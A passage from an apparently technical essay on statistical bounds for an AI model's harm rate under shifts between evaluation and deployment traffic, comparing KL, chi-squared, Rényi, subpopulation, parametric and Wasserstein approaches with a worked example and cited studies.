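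An evaluator could apply the same rule to prompts. In the example, the shift between groups is 0.16 on their scale, and the rule gives an upper limit on the harm rate of about 0.89%, ignoring sampling error, which is less than half the KL bound of 2.1%. However, the disguised requests would break the rule, because they cause a shift of 0.26 within one group and raise the harm rate to 1.23%. Jin and colleagues attribute their pattern to many small, random differences between sites and limit their claims to similar settings, whereas people who copy a successful attack don't shift the distribution at random.

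### Using past shifts

A developer with older products can measure how much those products' traffic changed from one period to the next, or between the last test before a launch and the launch itself, and set the radius to a high value from that record. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) follows this approach for a different kind of set, training a model to predict a high quantile of the forecast error under current conditions and using that prediction as a starting value for the radius.

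The record of past shifts has to be fairly long. If past and future shifts are equally likely to come in any order, the chance that the next one exceeds the largest of n past shifts is 1/(n + 1). That is about 8% with 12 monthly changes and 5% with 19. A new product, a new group of users or a new ability such as browsing the web can make the next shift unlike earlier ones. Past divergences between categories also leave out changes within them, so a radius based on those divergences is likely to be too small.

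The developer can instead choose a radius that would have made past bounds hold. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) selects a radius this way, also without a KL ball, by counting how often the resulting bound holds on a fixed collection of data batches. It notes that a bound can hold for a batch's average even if the ambiguity set doesn't contain the whole distribution.

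The two methods can give very different answers. Reweighting the evaluation to the deployment mix in the table raises the harm rate from 0.135% to 0.29%, and a radius of 0.0007 nats would cover that increase. The divergence between the mixes is 0.039 nats, about 55 times as much. Most changes in what people ask have little to do with harm, so a radius that has covered past harm rates can be far smaller than the actual divergence. Such a radius is reasonable for forecasting if future shifts resemble past ones. But it does not support the claim that the harm rate is at most B for every distribution within the measured divergence, and it leaves little room for a shift towards the prompts that cause the most harm.

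### Reporting stability

Another response is to reverse the question. The decision maker states the highest harm rate they would accept, and the evaluator reports how far the distribution would have to move to exceed it. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, call this distance the system's *stability*. For a cost R and a limit y above the average cost under P, they define it as

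I_y(P) = inf { KL(Q||P) : E_Q[R] ≥ y }.

The search over distributions again reduces to a search for one number:

I_y(P) = sup over λ { λy − ln E_P[exp(λR)] }.

The λ here corresponds to the reciprocal of the λ in the dual for the worst-case harm rate. Among the distributions that reach the limit, the one with the least divergence from P is again an exponential tilt of P. Namkoong and colleagues estimate stability by replacing the average under P with the sample average.

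For a yes-or-no harm, stability is the left side of the yes-or-no equation with q set to the limit. In the example, the stability for a 1% limit is

0.01 ln(0.01/0.00135) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.99865) ≈ 0.011 nats.

Sampling error can make the stability estimate too high. Stability falls as the harm rate under P rises, so the evaluator can get a 95% lower limit on stability by calculating it from the harm rate's upper confidence limit, 0.186%.

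| Highest acceptable harm rate | Stability from the measured rate (nats) | 95% lower limit (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.0029 | 0.0018 |
| 1% | 0.011 | 0.0087 |
| 2% | 0.035 | 0.030 |
| 5% | 0.133 | 0.118 |

If the evaluation had found no harmful responses in its 20,000 prompts, the sample estimate of the stability would be infinite. The upper confidence limit on the harm rate would be 0.015%, which would put the stability for a 1% limit at 0.032 nats or more. Because that bound is below the 0.039 nats in the table, even this result couldn't show that the harm rate would stay below 1% under every shift of that size.

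Namkoong and colleagues worked out how precisely anyone can estimate stability when costs have no upper limit. They considered costs whose tails resemble those of a gamma distribution, so that the probability of a cost above t falls roughly like exp(−σt). Their class also has a shape parameter α, between 0.5 and 1. With n observations, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the best achievable error shrinks in proportion to

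- n^(−1/2) when σy is less than 2α, and
- n^(−α/(σy)) when σy is 2α or more.

The change comes from the average of exp(λR). A higher limit y requires a larger λ, which in this class can be as large as σ − α/y. Once λ exceeds σ/2, exp(λR) may have infinite variance, and its sample average converges more slowly. σ − α/y reaches σ/2 exactly when σy = 2α.

For example, if σ = 1 and α = 0.75, the change comes at a limit of 1.5. At a limit of 3, the error shrinks only as n^(−1/4), so cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many observations instead of 100 times. To prove that no estimator can do better, Namkoong and colleagues constructed two distributions that differ mainly in their tails. The distributions have different stabilities, but samples from them are hard to tell apart. If σ can also vary between the distributions in the class, no estimator's error shrinks faster than 1/log n.

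This slowdown matters when an evaluator measures harm in money or another quantity with no maximum. It doesn't affect a yes-or-no harm, because exp(λR) then takes only two values and its variance is finite.

### Experiments with queues and health surveys

Namkoong and colleagues tested stability on two problems where they could also observe performance after a shift. In the first, a single server handled three types of job, and each job's cost grew with the square of its time in the system. They compared three ways of choosing the next job: a simple rule based on how fast a job's cost is growing, multiplied by the speed of service; a neural network trained on the simulation (DQN); and first come, first served. They ran each for 100,000 simulated periods and set the cost limit at about twice DQN's average.

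| Policy | Average cost | Stability (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 1,904 | 0.236 |
| DQN | 1,869 | 0.225 |
| First come, first served | 2,337 | 0.108 |

DQN had the lowest average cost, but the simple rule was slightly more stable, and this advantage grew as the limit rose. The researchers then simulated five specific shifts, including sudden surges in arrivals and a gradual slowing of service. The simple rule was considerably more robust to them than DQN.

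For the second problem, the researchers trained three models on 2015 data from the US National Health Interview Survey to predict whether a low-income person had visited a doctor in the past two weeks. They allowed only ten of the 396 recorded characteristics to shift, including employment, education and Medicaid enrolment, and assumed that everything else would keep the same relationship to those ten. This is similar to prompt-level reweighting, but it reweights kinds of people instead of prompts. They set the limit at an error rate of 44%, about three times the lowest test error.

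| Model | Test error | Stability (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 14.87% | 0.638 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.965 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.709 |

LightGBM had the lowest test error and the lowest stability. Its performance fell substantially on survey data from later years, up to 2018, but the performance of the other two models did not. Namkoong and colleagues traced the fall to LightGBM's heavy reliance on the number of home visits by health workers, which had changed considerably. Logistic regression had a much higher stability score than the random forest, yet the two performed similarly in later years. They take this as a sign that the measure may be too conservative for such fine comparisons.

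In both experiments, stability distinguished systems with similar averages because the costs or error rates varied from case to case. When harm is yes-or-no and individual responses are reweighted, there is no such variation, so stability and the worst-case bound both rank models in the same order as their average harm rates. To get a ranking that can differ, an evaluator has to use graded harms, estimates of each prompt's harm probability, or categories.

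*Stability Evaluation of Large Language Models via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Liu, Li and colleagues) measures the stability of eight open language models, using 330 forbidden questions and 1,000 general ones. Its measure allows prompts to change in wording as well as frequency, and reduces to reweighting alone if the wording is fixed. The models' ranking depends on the chosen error limit and on the relative penalties for the two kinds of change.

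### The s-value

*The s-value* (Gupta and Rothenhäusler, 2021) proposes almost the same measure for statistical findings. The s-value is exp(−d), where d is the smallest KL divergence that would bring an estimate to zero and so put its sign in doubt. It lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 means that a tiny shift could overturn the finding. To use it for a harm rate, an evaluator first subtracts the limit from the rate. The example's stability of 0.011 nats for a 1% limit gives an s-value of 0.989.

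Gupta and Rothenhäusler illustrate the measure with Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets with nearly identical summary statistics. A straight line fitted to any of them has a slope of 0.5 with a p-value of 0.002, but the s-values of the slope are 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0. A modest shift could reduce the slope to zero in the first two sets, while no reweighting could do so in the last two.

They also define a *directional s-value*, for shifts that change only how common certain characteristics are. Everything else must keep the same distribution among cases that share those characteristics. For Anscombe's first data set, the s-value falls from 0.465 to 0 when only the distribution of the points' horizontal positions can shift.

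In the example, if only the shares of the five groups can change, the smallest shift that reaches a 1% harm rate is about 0.36 nats, roughly 32 times the unrestricted figure. Attempted misuse would have to grow from 1% of use to 17%, and personal crisis from 2% to about 5%. The evaluator can use this result to decide which shares to find out about before release.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler recommend using directional s-values in this way, and tested the approach on data from a job-training experiment in the 1970s. The programme appeared to raise earnings by $1,637 in one group of participants and to lower them by $848 in another. They started with a sample made up mostly of the second group, then reweighted it to match the average age, education and earlier earnings of the people they had left out. The reweighted estimate was closer to the effect among those people than the estimate without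 reweighting.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating s-values above 0.6 as a sign of instability, although they say the threshold should depend on the expected shift. An s-value of 0.6 corresponds to 0.51 nats. For a rare harm, no evaluation could show that a system meets this cut-off. With a 1% limit and response-level reweighting, its harm rate under P would have to be below 1 in 10²⁴. Even the directional figure of 0.36 nats gives an s-value of 0.70, which would count as unstable.

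### Whether stability avoids choosing a radius

Namkoong and colleagues present stability as a way to avoid choosing a radius. They argue that people find it hard to reason about the size of a distribution shift but can say what loss or error rate they would tolerate. They compare this approach to one used in the debate over smoking and lung cancer, where researchers calculated how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to explain away the link. The finding held up because the required strength was unrealistic.

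A limit is easier to state as a harm rate than in nats, but the resulting radius is still in nats, and someone has to judge whether a shift of that size is plausible. The smoking calculation persuaded people because they had some idea of how strong a hidden cause could be. Few people have a comparable sense of whether 0.011 nats is a large shift.

The two approaches are also equivalent, because the worst-case harm rate at radius ρ is within the limit exactly when ρ is no greater than the stability. A decision maker who approves a release because its stability is 0.011 nats is assuming that the deployment is within 0.011 nats of the evaluation, just as if they had chosen that radius at the start. If they then learn that the mix of categories alone has moved by 0.039 nats, the guarantee no longer holds, although the harm rate may still be only 0.29%.

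Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about two related methods for making decisions. One takes a radius. The other, *robust satisficing*, takes a target loss and chooses the decision whose losses above the target grow most slowly as the distribution moves away. Using a different distance, they found that the radius works better when the size of the shift is known but its direction isn't, and that the target can work better when the direction is known but the size is badly underestimated. Without any information about the shift, there is no principled way to choose either the radius or the target.

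Stability is useful because readers who disagree about the plausible size of a shift can all use the same published figure. A directional version can also describe the nearest dangerous deployment in ordinary terms, such as misuse reaching 17% of traffic, and a team that monitors abuse may have a good idea whether that could happen. But a reader who sees the stability first may be tempted to dismiss any larger shift as implausible. The evaluator should therefore write down a plausible range for the shift, with the evidence for it, before computing the stability.

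In the example, an evaluator might allow 0.04 nats for changes in the mix of categories and up to 0.1 nats for changes within them. The stability of 0.011 nats is well below the first allowance alone, so the unrestricted bound can't support a 1% limit. The directional stability of 0.36 nats is well above the two allowances combined, but it applies only if the harm rate within each group stays the same. The disguised misuse requests raised the harm rate above 1% with a total shift of 0.092 nats.

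## Why the bound is loose for rare harms, and how to tighten it

Making a model safer lowers its worst-case harm rate much less than its harm rate in the evaluation. At a radius of 0.1 nats, when a harm becomes 10,000 times rarer in the evaluation, its worst-case rate falls by a factor of only about 7.

| Measured harm rate | Worst case at 0.1 nats | Worst case divided by measured rate |
|---|---|---|
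| 1% | 8.1% | 8 |
| 0.1% | 3.7% | 37 |
| 0.01% | 2.3% | 230 |
| 0.0001% | 1.2% | 12,000 |

GPT-5.4's production rate for disallowed responses about violence is 13.7 per 100,000, and its worst-case rate would be 2.4%. Keeping the worst-case rate below 1% would require a harm rate under P of less than 1 in 6 million, and showing that at 95% confidence would take about 18 million prompts with no harmful responses. Keeping it below 0.1% would require a harm rate under P of less than 1 in 10⁴⁶, which no test could establish.

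### Where the looseness comes from

The yes-or-no formula is exact, so the ball really does contain a distribution with each of these harm rates. For a rare harm, the harmless items lower the divergence by about q, which leaves

q × (ln(q/p) − 1) ≈ ρ.

Suppose a harm has a probability of one in a million under P and the opponent raises it to 1% of use. The harmful items then need a likelihood ratio of 10,000. In the KL divergence, that ratio enters only through its logarithm, 9.2, weighted by the 1% of use it applies to. After a small negative term from the other 99%, the total divergence is about 0.08 nats, which fits inside the ball. If the harm were a thousand times rarer, the logarithm for the same 1% target would rise only to 16.1, and the opponent could still reach a harm rate of about 0.7% within the ball.

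As p approaches zero, ln(1/p) comes to dominate the bracket, so the worst case eventually falls in proportion to

ρ / ln(1/p).

This approximation describes how the bound shrinks but is not a substitute for computing it. At a harm rate of one in a million, it gives 0.7%, while the exact bound is 1.2%.

*Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) derives the same rate for large losses. If the probability of a loss above x falls like 1/x^β under the reference distribution, the worst-case probability in a KL ball of radius ρ falls only like ρ/(β ln x). With β = 2, raising the threshold from 1,000 dollars to 1 million makes exceeding it a million times less likely under the reference distribution, but only halves the worst-case probability given by the formula.

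In *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019) argue that a useful bound on a rare event needs control over all the moments of the log likelihood ratio. They point out that KL divergence controls only the mean. Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, add that relative errors usually matter more than absolute ones when an event is rare. An extra percentage point increases a 20% harm rate by a twentieth, but it makes a 0.01% rate about 100 times as large.

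To get a tighter bound, the evaluator has to assume more about the shift. They can assume a limit on how much more common any one item becomes, or assume that only certain features of the prompts change.

### Capping the likelihood ratio

The simplest extra assumption is that no item becomes more than M times as common. The harm rate then can't exceed M times its value under P:

worst case = min(1, Mp).

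With M = 3, the example's measured rate of 0.135% gives a bound of 0.405%, about a tenth of the KL bound. Using the 95% upper limit of 0.186% instead gives 0.56%. Unlike the KL bound, this bound falls in proportion to the measured rate.

A cap of 3 on Q/P allows exactly those distributions Q that describe a subpopulation making up at least a third of P. If Q never exceeds 3P, then (3P − Q)/2 is also a distribution, and P is a mixture of one third Q and two thirds that distribution. Conversely, nothing can be more than three times as common in a third of the prompts as it is in all of them. Subbaswamy and colleagues describe the same set as a ball whose radius limits the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio.

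The cap and the KL ball allow different shifts. The worst case under a cap of 3 is 0.0018 nats from P, but other distributions that satisfy the cap can be up to ln 3, or 1.1 nats, away.

A cap is hard to defend for free text, because a rare kind of prompt can grow much more than the group it belongs to. In the deployment mix from the previous section, disguised misuse requests grew by a factor of 27, from 20 in 20,000 prompts to 2.7% of use, although no group more than tripled. The harm rate rose to 1.23%, three times the bound given by a cap of 3 based on the group shares. The total shift was only 0.092 nats, and the KL bound of 4.1% still held.

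Birrell and colleagues raise a similar objection to capping the likelihood ratio. They fitted a model to the lifetimes of 124 lithium-ion batteries and wanted to test it against alternatives in which very early failures were more common. Under some of those alternatives, the likelihood ratio grows without limit as the lifetime approaches zero, so any cap would have excluded them.

### Chi-squared divergence

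An evaluator who can't justify a hard cap can choose a measure that penalises large likelihood ratios more heavily than KL does. Chi-squared divergence averages the squared distance of each ratio from 1:

χ²(Q||P) = E_P[(r − 1)²].

For a yes-or-no harm, the opponent again gives all harmful items one weight and all harmless items another. The divergence is then (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)), and setting it equal to a limit δ gives

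worst case = p + √(δ p(1 − p)),

or 100% if this exceeds 1. With δ = 0.2, the example's worst case is 1.8%, the same figure that the square-root approximation gave for a KL radius of 0.1.

For graded losses, Kuhn and colleagues show that the mean plus √δ standard deviations is an upper bound on the worst case. This bound can be too high because reaching it may require negative weights on the mildest outcomes. *Computing lower expectations with respect to total variation distance and chi-squared divergence* (2026) gives an exact formula for the worst case over any finite list of outcomes. The formula changes form at certain radii, where the worst-case reweighting stops giving any weight to the mildest remaining outcomes.

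The chi-squared bound shrinks with the square root of the harm rate, faster than the KL bound but slower than a cap.

| Measured harm rate | KL, 0.1 nats | Chi-squared, 0.2 | Ratio of at most 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 5.4% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 3.7% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| 0.01% | 2.3% | 0.46% | 0.03% |
| 0.0001% | 1.2% | 0.045% | 0.0003% |

The chi-squared bound still gets looser, relative to the measured rate, as harms get rarer. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2019) found the same scaling in a related problem in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*. They wanted to bound the relative change in a rare event's probability p when a model's parameters change slightly. The standard bound, which uses variances, grows like 1/√p, so they call it "rather useless".

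A chi-squared limit of 0.2 is comparable to a KL limit of 0.1 only for shifts that keep every likelihood ratio close to 1, because KL divergence is then about half of chi-squared. This approximation can fail for larger shifts. The change in the mix of groups alone has a chi-squared divergence of 0.099, well within the limit. Adding the disguised requests raises it to 0.74, almost four times the limit, while the KL divergence stays below 0.1. Justifying a KL limit of 0.1 nats therefore does not justify a chi-squared limit of 0.2.

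### Rényi divergence

Rényi divergences form a family that runs from KL divergence to the cap. For an order α above 1,

D_α(Q||P) = ln(E_P[r^α]) / (α − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1. It equals ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio as α goes to infinity. Higher orders give more weight to the items whose share grows most.

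Atar and colleagues, Dupuis and colleagues, and Birrell and colleagues divide by α(α − 1) instead of the α − 1 used here, so their order-2 divergence is half of ours. Using a radius from one convention in a formula from the other gives the wrong bound.

In the convention used here, the bound that Atar and colleagues prove for the probability of any event becomes

harm rate under Q ≤ (p × exp(D_α))^((α − 1)/α).

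The bound is convenient but often loose. With a chi-squared divergence of 0.2, the order-2 version gives √(1.2 × 0.00135), or 4.0%, although the exact worst case is 1.8%. An evaluator who limits a single order can instead solve

q^α p^(1−α) + (1 − q)^α (1 − p)^(1−α) = exp((α − 1)D_α)

for q above p, using the same bisection as for KL. This is exact because, for a given harm rate, the divergence is lowest when all harmful items share one weight and all harmless items share another.

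The next table applies each measure to the same two shifts. One is the change in the mix of groups, and the other adds the rise in disguised misuse requests. Each bound uses the shift's actual divergence as its divergence limit, though an evaluator wouldn't normally know that value.

| Measure | Mix only: divergence | Mix only: bound | With disguised requests: divergence | With disguised requests: bound |
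|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.039 | 2.1% | 0.092 | 3.8% |
| Chi-squared | 0.099 | 1.3% | 0.74 | 3.3% |
| Rényi, order 4 | 0.27 | 0.75% | 2.1 | 3.4% |
| Largest ratio | 3 | 0.41% | 27 | 3.6% |
| Actual harm rate | | 0.29% | | 1.23% |

For the change in prompt mix, each stricter measure brings the bound closer to the actual rate. But once one kind of prompt becomes 27 times as common, all four measures give nearly the same bound. The stricter measures therefore help only if the evaluator has good reason to think no such surge will happen.

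Birrell and colleagues use a description of how the likelihood ratio could be distributed across P, supplied by the user, to limit every Rényi divergence above order 1. In one family of distributions they consider, the share of prompts that become at least t times as common falls as a power of t. Suppose that share is 1/(4t²) for every t above one half, so that 1 prompt in 400 becomes at least 10 times as common. The KL divergence is then 0.31 nats. For the example's harm rate of 0.135%, their method gives a bound of 9.5%, slightly worse than the KL bound of 9.3%. For a harm rate of one in a million, their bound is 0.35%, and the KL bound is 3.3%.

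Birrell and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared KL and Rényi bounds computed from identical assumptions about the likelihood ratio. Each Rényi bound was tighter than the KL bound for events rarer than some threshold and looser for more common ones. The tightest Rényi bound used an upper limit on the log likelihood ratio as well as its mean and variance. Since computing both kinds of bound takes little extra work, they recommend taking the smaller, which is valid as long as the assumptions behind both are true.

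### Reweighting categories only

The worst case in the KL ball singles out the 27 harmful responses, which no plausible change in what people ask would do. If the opponent can change only the shares of the five prompt groups, the dual uses each group's share P(c) and harm rate h(c):

min over λ > 0 of { λ ln Σ P(c) exp(h(c)/λ) + λρ }.

At a radius of 0.1 nats, the worst case falls from 4.1% to about 0.5%. The worst mix is easy to describe.

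| Prompt group | Harm rate | Share of P | Share in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat | 0.007% | 70% | 62.6% |
| Coding | 0.025% | 20% | 18.0% |
| Health and legal | 0.5% | 7% | 7.7% |
| Personal crisis | 2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Attempted misuse | 5% | 1% | 7.5% |

The measured divergence between the mixes is 0.039 nats. At that divergence, the worst-case harm rate is 0.34%, compared with 2.1% for response-level reweighting. Direct reweighting to the observed mix gave 0.29%, so not knowing which way the mix will move raises the evaluator's estimate by only 0.05 percentage points.

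The radius is also easier to set, because this bound needs only the divergence between the category mixes, which an evaluator can measure from past traffic.

In return, the evaluator must assume, as with direct reweighting, that no category's harm rate rises. The disguised requests break this assumption. The resulting overall rate is 1.23%, more than double the category bound of 0.5%, even though the full shift is within 0.1 nats. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports the same kind of failure in experiments where ignoring unobserved variables made estimates of performance on the target distribution too optimistic.

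An evaluator can allow for some change within categories by raising each category's harm rate before computing the bound. Doubling every rate doubles the bound, to 1.0%. But the misuse rate in the example rose sevenfold, and allowing for a similar rise in every category would raise the bound to 3.6%, close to the response-level figure.

Sampling error also matters more here, because the bound depends most on the smallest groups. The misuse rate comes from 10 harmful responses to 200 prompts. If the evaluator divides the 5% allowance for error equally among the five groups, the upper limit for misuse is nearly 10%. Using all five upper limits in the formula, while treating the shares under P as known, raises the bound from 0.5% to just over 1%. Collecting more misuse and crisis prompts from the same traffic would bring the bound back down.

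Finer categories make the assumption more believable but raise the bound, which returns to 4.1% when each category contains one prompt. The evaluator has to choose the categories without looking at which responses were harmful. Otherwise, they could choose categories that give almost any bound between 0.135%, the value for a single category, and 4.1%.

### Worst subpopulations

The cap and the restriction to categories can be combined. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, ask how badly a fixed model performs on any subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data. The user chooses the attributes Z that can define a subpopulation, such as a person's age or the length of a prompt. If μ(Z) is the average loss for people or prompts with attributes Z, the answer is

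min over η of { η + E_P[max(μ(Z) − η, 0)] / α },

which is the average of μ(Z) over the worst share α of the data. In finance, this is the conditional value-at-risk.

The method was developed because it is hard to list vulnerable groups in advance. In one example, a model predicts the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, and its errors look quite different when age and race are considered together rather than separately. A search over all large enough subpopulations will find such combinations without anyone naming them first.

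The choice of attributes runs from a single variable to the complete input and outcome, which is the most cautious choice and corresponds to response-level reweighting. For the running example, the two versions give:

| Smallest subpopulation | Any responses | Five groups only |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.41% | 0.39% |
| 10% | 1.35% | 1.25% |
| 5% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 13.5% | 5% |

Restricting the subpopulation to groups makes little difference when it has to be large, because it must then include many harmless responses anyway. The restriction matters once α falls to the size of the riskiest groups.

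A subpopulation's size is easier to discuss than a radius in nats. Li, Namkoong and Xia suggest setting α to the size of a group the evaluator already cares about. In the warfarin data, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over makes up 5%, so α = 5% covers every group of at least that size. An evaluator can also fix an acceptable loss and report the smallest α that meets it. For a harm limit of 1%, the example gives α = 0.135%/1% = 13.5%, so every subpopulation of at least that size has a harm rate of 1% or less. This α is the counterpart of stability, and it also requires someone to judge whether real users could resemble a smaller slice of the evaluation.

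The method is harder to apply with detailed attributes, because each item's loss is observed but μ(Z) is unknown. Li, Namkoong and Xia train a model on part of the data to predict the loss from Z, use it on the rest to find the worst subpopulation, and average the predicted losses there. To correct for prediction error, they add the average of actual minus predicted loss in that subpopulation. They then swap the two parts of the data and repeat, so that every item contributes.

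Subbaswamy and colleagues had proposed a similar estimator, which they also described as corrected for the prediction model's errors. Li, Namkoong and Xia say that the proof contains mistakes and that the estimator doesn't appear to have this property. The dispute matters little with a handful of categories, since simple averages are then accurate enough. Subbaswamy and colleagues also warn that prediction models tend to smooth over small regions of high loss, which can make the worst case look better than it is. For rare harms, this problem matters more than the dispute.

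### Holding some things fixed

Subbaswamy and colleagues' method also lets the user hold some variables fixed while others shift. Their example is a model that diagnoses sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, partly from laboratory tests. Hospitals differ in how readily they order tests, even for similar patients, so the researchers kept the distribution of demographics and disease fixed and looked for the worst subpopulation that differed only in who was tested.

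The researchers checked the result at a second hospital with similar patients, where doctors ordered the test for 23% of patients instead of 11%. In the original data, the worst subpopulation with a 23% testing rate contained 39% of the patients. The model's accuracy at the second hospital roughly matched its estimated accuracy on that subpopulation. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose the subpopulation size using the second hospital's testing rate, which nobody would know before a deployment.

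Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) object in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* that a worst subpopulation can be implausible even when some variables are fixed. In their simulated hospital, doctors test about 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. The worst 20% of each group can therefore consist entirely of untested sick patients and tested healthy ones, since each makes up more than 20% of its group. No hospital would test only its healthy patients, but someone who picked 20% as a reasonable size might not notice that they had allowed this.

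A cap on likelihood ratios has the same weakness in the running example. Because harmful responses make up no more than 5% of any prompt group, the worst third of each group can include all of them. The overall bound is therefore still 0.4%, even if the group shares stay fixed.

### Parametric shifts

Thams and colleagues propose describing the possible shifts directly. The user chooses which conditional probabilities might change and gives each a formula with a few adjustable numbers. For the laboratory test, one number could raise or lower the log-odds of testing for all patients, and another could change them further for sick patients. Limiting the size of these numbers rules out the absurd policy.

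The same approach works for prompt groups. Suppose the evaluator believes that health and legal questions, personal crises and attempted misuse could each become up to three times as common relative to everyday chat and coding, whose proportions to each other stay the same. In the worst case, all three triple. After rescaling, misuse makes up 2.5% of use, personal crises 5%, and health and legal questions 17.5%, and the harm rate is 0.32%. This shift is 0.092 nats from P, so the KL ball of radius 0.1 contains it, but a tripling is easier to discuss with product managers who are unfamiliar with nats.

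An evaluator can also easily set the limits slightly too low. In the observed mix, misuse became 3.3 times as common relative to everyday chat and coding combined, just outside the assumed range. The harm rate stayed below 0.32% only because the other two risky groups grew less than the evaluator had allowed.

With five groups, an evaluator can calculate the worst case by hand. With many parameters the search becomes difficult, and reweighted estimates can be very noisy. Thams and colleagues instead approximate the loss near P by a quadratic function of the parameters δ:

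E_δ[L] ≈ E_P[L] + δᵀg + ½ δᵀHδ.

The slopes g and curvatures H come from the original data, and standard software quickly finds the worst δ within a given length.

They tested this on a model that classifies the gender of computer-generated faces. Thirty-one parameters controlled how often attributes such as baldness or lipstick occurred together. Across 100 simulated data sets, the shifts found by the quadratic method cut average accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4%, close to the method's estimate of 86.3%. Searching with reweighted estimates found milder shifts, which cut accuracy only to 88.9%, but the estimated accuracy was 82.1%. The search had selected shifts for which the estimate happened to be far too low. An evaluator who uses reweighting to search for a bad deployment should therefore check the result on fresh data.

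Thams and colleagues acknowledge that their worst case may be misleadingly optimistic if the chosen shifts leave out an important real change. Their method can alter how often attributes occur together, but not what images with the same attributes look like. Applied to prompts, it would miss the disguised requests unless someone had labeled disguises. The quadratic formula is an approximation that is less reliable for larger shifts, so its result is an estimate rather than a guaranteed upper bound.

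### Wasserstein balls

All the methods so far keep to prompts that P could have produced. A *Wasserstein ball* also includes new prompts that are similar to them. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least total cost of turning one into the other, where moving an item costs its probability multiplied by the distance it moves. With a radius w and a distance d between prompts, the worst-case harm rate is

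min over λ ≥ 0 of { λw + E_P[max over x′ of (h(x′) − λ d(x, x′))] }.

For each test prompt x, the inner search looks for a nearby prompt x′ with a higher harm probability. The bound can then account for a new wording of an old request, which would be infinitely far away under KL divergence if P could never produce it. But the evaluator needs to know h(x′) for prompts that nobody has tested. Subbaswamy and colleagues leave this extension to future work and note that such balls are hard to compute with and often require restrictions on the loss or the distance.

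The larger difficulty is defining d, because prompts that differ by one word can have opposite meanings and prompts with no words in common can have the same meaning. *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (2025), which uses Wasserstein balls in training language models on people's preferences, doesn't need a distance between prompts. Its balls contain distributions of a single number, the gap in score between two responses to the same prompt, and the prompts themselves stay fixed.

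Liu and colleagues define a distance between prompts for their stability measure. It compares the prompts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and multiplies the result by the ratio of the prompts' lengths. If GPT-4 judges that the two prompts ask different questions, the distance is infinite. The published formula uses the similarity of the embeddings where one would expect their dissimilarity, so taken literally it gives close paraphrases a larger distance than loose ones. This is probably a slip, but even the corrected version depends on which embedding model and which judge the evaluator picks. No one can search all possible texts, so Liu and colleagues search a limited set of rewordings written by another model, and the true worst case could be higher than the one they find.

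A Wasserstein bound is most useful when harm changes gradually with distance. If h(x) changes by at most K per unit of distance, the harm rate can rise by at most K × w. Language models don't seem to behave this way, since the rewordings that Angell and colleagues tried sometimes changed the harm probability by several orders of magnitude. If the distance treats such rewordings as close, K must be very large, and the bound is too loose to use. Treating them as far apart would keep the bound low, but would exclude the rewordings that the Wasserstein ball was supposed to cover.

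## Changes that reweighting cannot represent

A KL bound is conservative only if every kind of prompt that occurs in deployment had some chance of appearing in the evaluation, and the model responds to each prompt the same way in deployment as in the evaluation. If either condition fails, the actual harm rate can exceed the bound, even if the evaluator measured the change in the mix of prompts accurately.

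### Prompts outside the support

The *support* of P is the set of prompts to which P gives positive probability. Suppose one kind of prompt makes up a share ε of deployment and a share s of P. Merging all other prompts into a single category can only lower the divergence, so

KL(Q||P) ≥ ε ln(ε/s) + (1 − ε) ln((1 − ε)/(1 − s)).

As s approaches zero, the first term grows without limit while the second stays close to −ε. At s = 0 the divergence is infinite, even if ε is one in a billion. Kuhn and colleagues show that the same is true of every divergence whose penalty grows faster than linearly in the likelihood ratio. Chi-squared divergence is one of these, so switching to it doesn't help.

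Reweighting within a radius of 0.1 nats can raise a kind of prompt that P produces once in 6 million draws to 1% of use, but it can't introduce a kind that P never produces.

The support that matters is that of P, not that of the sample. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) proves that if the ball is centred on recorded outcomes, a finite KL divergence restricts every distribution in it to those outcomes. To avoid this restriction, *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) combines the divergence with a second distance that lets outcomes move slightly. A bound stated in terms of P doesn't need the second distance.

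In the example, P is recent traffic to an earlier version of the assistant. If the new version is the first to accept file attachments, every message with an attachment is outside the support of P. Questions about events after the sample was taken are also outside it.

### Allowing for a share of new use

The repair is to treat deployment as a mixture,

Q = (1 − ε)Q₀ + εR,

where Q₀ lies in the KL ball and R can be any distribution. The harm rate under Q₀ is at most B, and under R it is at most 100%. The harm rate under Q is therefore at most

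(1 − ε)B + ε.

This is Huber's 1964 contamination model. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, prove the corresponding formula for general losses, in which the largest possible loss replaces 100%. The worst case is therefore infinite if losses have no maximum. To avoid this, they find a set that contains most of the data, allow contamination only inside it, and bound the remaining losses separately.

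The correction matters most for the tightest bounds. The table shows it applied to two of the example's bounds at 0.1 nats, one that allows reweighting of individual responses and one that allows reweighting of only the five prompt groups.

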